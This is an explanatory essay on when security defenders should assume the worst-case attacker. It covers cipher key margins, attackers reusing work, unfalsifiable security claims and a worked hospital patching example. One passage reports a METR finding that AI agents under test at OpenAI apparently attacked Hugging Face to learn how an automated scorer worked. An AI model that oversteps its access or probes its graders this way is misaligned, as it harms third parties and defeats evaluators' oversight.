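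Shannon compared his assumption about what the enemy knows to game theory, in which the opponent "finds out" the strategy. The enemy knows how likely each key is but not which one the sender drew.

Unlimited resources are a separate assumption, and defending against an attacker who has them is much harder. Shannon showed that perfect secrecy against an enemy with unlimited time and labour requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages, so a gigabyte of random data needs a gigabyte of key. If the cipher has no weaknesses, a 16-byte key is enough against an attacker who can't search $2^{128}$ keys.

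Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, objects that cryptographers limited the attacker's computing power but still assume an "omnipotent programmer", who finds any attack that exists. He asks whether a system could become more secure by learning attackers' methods and adapting to them. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (2026) uses a game-theoretic model to argue that hiding how a system works is generally worse for security than inviting wide scrutiny. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, designers must plan as if the method were public, but they don't have to publish it. Gmail's malware defence benefited from a secret, which is consistent with the principle only if Google could replace that secret after a leak.

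### Work that attackers share

An attack may be expensive to build, but copying it costs almost nothing, and other attackers eventually get a copy. Some people conclude from this that a defender should treat attacks as free.

Suppose an exploit costs $100,000 to build and works against 50,000 small companies, each worth $20 on average to a criminal. Together the companies are worth $1 million, so the exploit is well worth building, and the owner of one company isn't safe just because $100,000 is far more than $20. Herley observes that cybercrime becomes a sustained problem only when criminals can spread one-time costs over many attacks, and he thinks everyone needs to defend against attacks that scale.

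The argument justifies ignoring only the costs that attackers share. If an attacker must pay a mule $60 per victim to cash out, getting the exploit for free doesn't remove that cost. Some attackers keep an exploit to themselves because wider use would expose it. Defenders can also make copying less useful. Herley's example is address space layout randomisation, which loads programs at unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit built for one machine may not work on the next.

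### Holes that attackers haven't needed yet

Attackers adapt to the defence. Those who take the easiest way in will look for the next easiest once the defender closes it. So it seems the defender must close every hole, including those nobody uses today.

Suppose the earlier attacker, who has one route worth $80 and another worth $50, also has a third that would lose $20. A successful attack by any route costs the company $100. Closing only the first route saves the company nothing, because the attacker switches to the second. Closing the first two saves the full $100. The third can stay open, because an attacker would lose money on it even if it were the only route left.

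The defender therefore has to estimate how much an attacker would earn from each route if the easier ones were closed. The defender also needs a margin, because the third route could become profitable if costs fall. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, accepts that attackers may ignore a hole while a cheaper one is open, but adds that switching usually has a cost.

### Decisions that outlast the estimates

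An attacker can record encrypted data now and decrypt it decades later, and the sender can't re-encrypt the attacker's copy. Estimates of the cost of an attack go out of date much sooner, as those for SHA-1 did. On this argument, the choice of encryption shouldn't depend on such estimates.

A large margin is usually enough. If computing costs fall fourfold every three years, as in Walker's forecast, an attack that costs $1 trillion today would cost about $1 million in 30 years. Adding 20 bits to the key would offset that fall, and more bits could be added to allow for better methods of attack. A system that relied on no limit to the attacker's computation would need keys as long as the data. Not every system needs a 30-year margin. Browsers can stop accepting a signature algorithm before forgeries become affordable, so a website's short-lived certificates need less protection than recorded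 messages.

Designers of general-purpose components don't know what their work will protect. The same cipher may protect a shopping list and a bank's transfers, and most users won't check whether it suits their needs. The designer should therefore arguably plan for the strongest attacker that any user might face.

Whether this is sensible depends on what the other users pay. Suppose one user in a million would lose $10 million without a stronger version of the component, and the rest would lose nothing. The stronger version is then worth up to $10 per user. At a cent each it is a bargain, but at $100 each the designer should offer it separately and explain what the ordinary version doesn't protect against, although some users will still choose wrongly.

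### Losses and goals that are hard to model

Some losses, such as deaths, have no agreed price, but a cost-benefit calculation often needs only a lower limit. A measure that costs $50,000 and reduces the chance of a disaster by one percentage point is worthwhile if the disaster is at least as bad as losing $5 million. People who disagree about the exact value may still agree that it is at least that high. The lack of an agreed price sometimes leads people to conclude that a defender should prevent these losses at any cost, but that rule doesn't help a defender choose between two measures that would each prevent deaths when the budget covers only one.

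Averages are less useful when losses are irreversible. A company with a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that destroys it has a 67 per cent chance of surviving for 20 years. Because it couldn't make up the loss later or learn from the attack, it has good reason to spend more on prevention than the average loss would justify.

Cost models can also omit an attacker's motive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that AI agents being tested at OpenAI seemed to have attacked the company Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked. A model of profit-seeking criminals would not have included that motive. A defender who can't list the possible motives has a reason to use the maximin strategy, because its guarantee holds whatever the attacker wants.

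That guarantee may be low, as it was for the bank that could have earned 2.49 but secured only 1. An attacker with unusual goals doesn't necessarily have unusual resources, so the defender can assume the worst about goals and still assume limits on the attacker's money, time and access, as RAND does with its attacker levels.

### Tests that are too easy

A defence that stops a weak attack may fail against a stronger one, which real attackers can use. Developers should therefore test a defence against the strongest attack they can devise. In 2018 researchers re-examined a group of newly published defences against adversarial examples and broke most of them. Many had looked strong only because gradient masking had defeated the attacks in the original tests. Researchers have since broken many other defences, including some for language models, by tailoring attacks to each one.

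This is a good argument for strong tests, because they take little effort compared with the harm a weak defence can do when people rely on it. But tests and proofs cover only the attacks that someone thought to consider. *Status Report on the First Round of the Development*, NIST's review of candidates for the AES encryption standard, describes DFC, a cipher whose designers had proved it secure against certain attacks. Other researchers then applied attacks from outside the proof's model to reduced versions of DFC. The designers accepted that a cipher with such a proof also has to be secure on other grounds.

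A defence that fails a strong test may still be worth keeping. The attack may need access that few real attackers have, and a more robust defence may cost more than the attacks it would prevent.

### Claims that no evidence can refute

Herley mainly objects to claims that a measure is necessary for security. People can observe that a system has failed, but not that it is secure, because an attack may still come. To disprove that security requires measure X, someone would have to find a system that is secure without X, and nobody can observe that. Herley had used a six-character password at a large online retailer for 15 years without incident, but this doesn't disprove the claim that such passwords are insecure. A claim that X is sufficient is easier to test, because one successful attack on a system with X refutes it.

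If an analyst building a threat model wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will reveal the mistake, but no observation will reveal that the analyst wrongly assumed they can. A worst-case model includes many assumptions about what attackers can do, so new information can give analysts a reason to add defences but not to remove any.

Herley shows where this can lead with the advice to use a different password for every account. A user with 100 accounts and random 40-bit passwords would have to remember about 4,525 random bits: 4,000 for the passwords and 525 for matching them to accounts. Unique passwords are sufficient to stop a breach at one site from spreading to another, but treating them as necessary for every account requires more than anyone can remember. When claims about security are unfalsifiable, users also have no way to decide which advice to drop.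 Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed widely about which advice mattered most.

Even the weaker claim that a measure improves security is hard to test, because the benefit appears only when there is an attack, just as lifeboats make no difference to passengers unless the ship sinks. If an attack affects one user in a million each year, researchers would need to follow millions of users for several years to detect a benefit. Herley's partial solution is to say in advance when a measure should make a visible difference. For example, a website's operators might predict that thieves who steal its password file will hijack accounts with long passwords less often than accounts with short ones. If the thieves hijack both equally often, the prediction was wrong.

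In *Practicing a Science of Security*, Spring, Moore and Pym (2017) argue that falsification is an outdated standard, in response to a later paper by Herley and van Oorschot that also criticised unfalsifiable claims. They say that philosophers of science now accept many other kinds of evidence, and that security researchers can use case studies, natural experiments and explanations of how an attack works. Such evidence gives defenders good reason to keep some defences whose benefits they can't measure directly. But Herley had written that his argument doesn't depend on whether unfalsifiable claims are scientific. His practical complaint is that nothing prompts defenders to drop wasteful measures, and other kinds of evidence answer it only if defenders also use them to identify and drop those measures.

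### Other costs of worst-case thinking

Schneier (2010), in *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, criticises the looser habit of imagining the worst possible outcome and acting as if it were certain. He argues that people who do this consider only half of the costs and benefits, rely on imagination instead of what they know, and expect anyone who proposes an action to prove that disaster is impossible. They can also defend opposite policies equally easily, because a nuclear power plant might melt down but a country without one might run short of power.

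A written threat model avoids some of this by limiting the analysis to listed attacks, and a maximin calculation can include the cost of defending, as it did in the inspection game. But Schneier's point about opposite policies still applies when the defence is dangerous. For example, installing a patch may stop a hospital's medical device from working, but leaving the device unpatched may let an attacker disable it.

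Preparing for the worst can also divert effort from preventing likelier attacks. Suppose a company can afford to prevent only one of two attacks. One has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing $2 million of damage, and the other has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $20 million. Preventing the likelier attack saves $200,000 a year on average, while preventing the more damaging one saves $20,000. Supporters of worst-case planning can reply that estimates for rare attacks are unreliable, but the 0.1 per cent estimate would have to be too low by at least a factor of ten to change the decision. A company that thinks its estimate could be that far off could compare its regrets instead, as in the earlier game with two attackers.

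These objections matter less when caution takes little effort, especially if the defender makes that effort only once. Herley's example is Diffie-Hellman key exchange. If a simpler method would have been enough, most of the waste is the one-time effort of analysing and implementing Diffie-Hellman. Longer keys also add little work for the defender. AES uses 14 rounds of computation with a 256-bit key and 10 with a 128-bit key, so encryption with the longer key takes about 40 per cent more work, while trying every key takes $2^{128}$ times as much.

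Robust training usually makes a model less accurate on ordinary inputs for as long as the model is in use. Patching everything requires new work for every flaw, although attackers use at most a few per cent of them. If a company faces 1,000 flaws a year, each takes two hours to patch and attackers would use 2 per cent, then 1,960 of the 2,000 hours go to flaws that nobody would have attacked. Some of that work is unavoidable because the company can't tell in advance which 20 flaws attackers would use. The total time is lower if one update fixes several flaws.

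### A checklist and three cases

The parts of these arguments that survive suggest six questions for a defender:

- Can attackers reuse the same work against many targets? If so, compare its cost with the value of all of them.
- Would the attack pay if the easier routes were closed?
- Could the defender correct a mistake before it caused permanent harm?
- Does the designer know what users will protect with the system?
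- Might someone with enough resources attack for reasons other than profit?
- What does full protection cost, does that cost recur, and what evidence would justify dropping it?

If full protection is cheap, one reason for caution is enough to justify assuming the worst case. If it is expensive, the defender should reserve that assumption for systems where a mistake would be permanent and a capable attacker is plausible. For other systems, it is better to model the attacker's costs and allow a margin for error. Strong tests are usually worthwhile either way.

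| | Cipher | Spam filter | Hospital's patching queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can attackers reuse their work? | Yes, against every user | Yes, in millions of messages | Yes, if the software is common |
| Can the defender correct mistakes in time? | Not for recorded data | Usually | Perhaps not if treatment stops |
| Does the designer or defender know the stakes? | No | Mostly | Mostly |
| What does the attacker want? | Could be anything | Mostly to get mail delivered | Mostly a ransom, sometimes disruption |
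| What does full protection cost? | Little | Lost legitimate mail | Staff time and unavailable equipment |

For the cipher, nearly every consideration favours assuming the worst case. Its designer should assume that the attacker knows the method, might target any message and will find the best attack. The only assumed limit should be on the attacker's computing power, and it should include a large safety margin.

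The designer of a spam filter should assume that spammers can learn how it behaves, because sending test messages costs little. But the designer shouldn't assume that spammers' goals are directly opposed to the filter's, since minimax filters did worse on later email than filters designed for spammers with their own goals. The designer can also retrain a spam filter after a mistake, whereas a filter that screens attachments for a government office needs stricter protection because one malicious file could do permanent damage.

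The hospital has the hardest choice. Suppose its staff have 40 hours for patching this month. All the figures in this example are invented.

| System | Hours to patch | Chance of attack | Harm if attacked | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-access server | 10 | 5% | $2 million | $100,000 |
| Office computers | 25 | 1% | $500,000 | $5,000 |
| Controller for drug pumps | 40 | 0.05% | $20 million | $10,000 |

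A worst-case planner would patch the pump controller, because an attack on it would do the most harm. That takes all 40 hours and leaves $105,000 of expected harm from the other systems. Patching the server and the office computers takes 35 hours and leaves only $10,000.

But attackers may respond to the patches. If one in ten of those who would have attacked the server turn to the pump controller instead, the chance of an attack on the controller rises from 0.05 to 0.55 per cent. The remaining expected harm is then $110,000, slightly more than under the worst-case plan.

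Suppose the staff can use the remaining five hours to move the pump controller to a separate network, which blocks 90 per cent of attacks on it. The expected harm then falls to $1,000 if attackers don't switch and $11,000 if one in ten do. The $20 million includes a value for patients' lives that nobody can set precisely, but a higher value would only strengthen the case for moving the controller. The hospital can then patch it when it is safe to take the pumps out of use.
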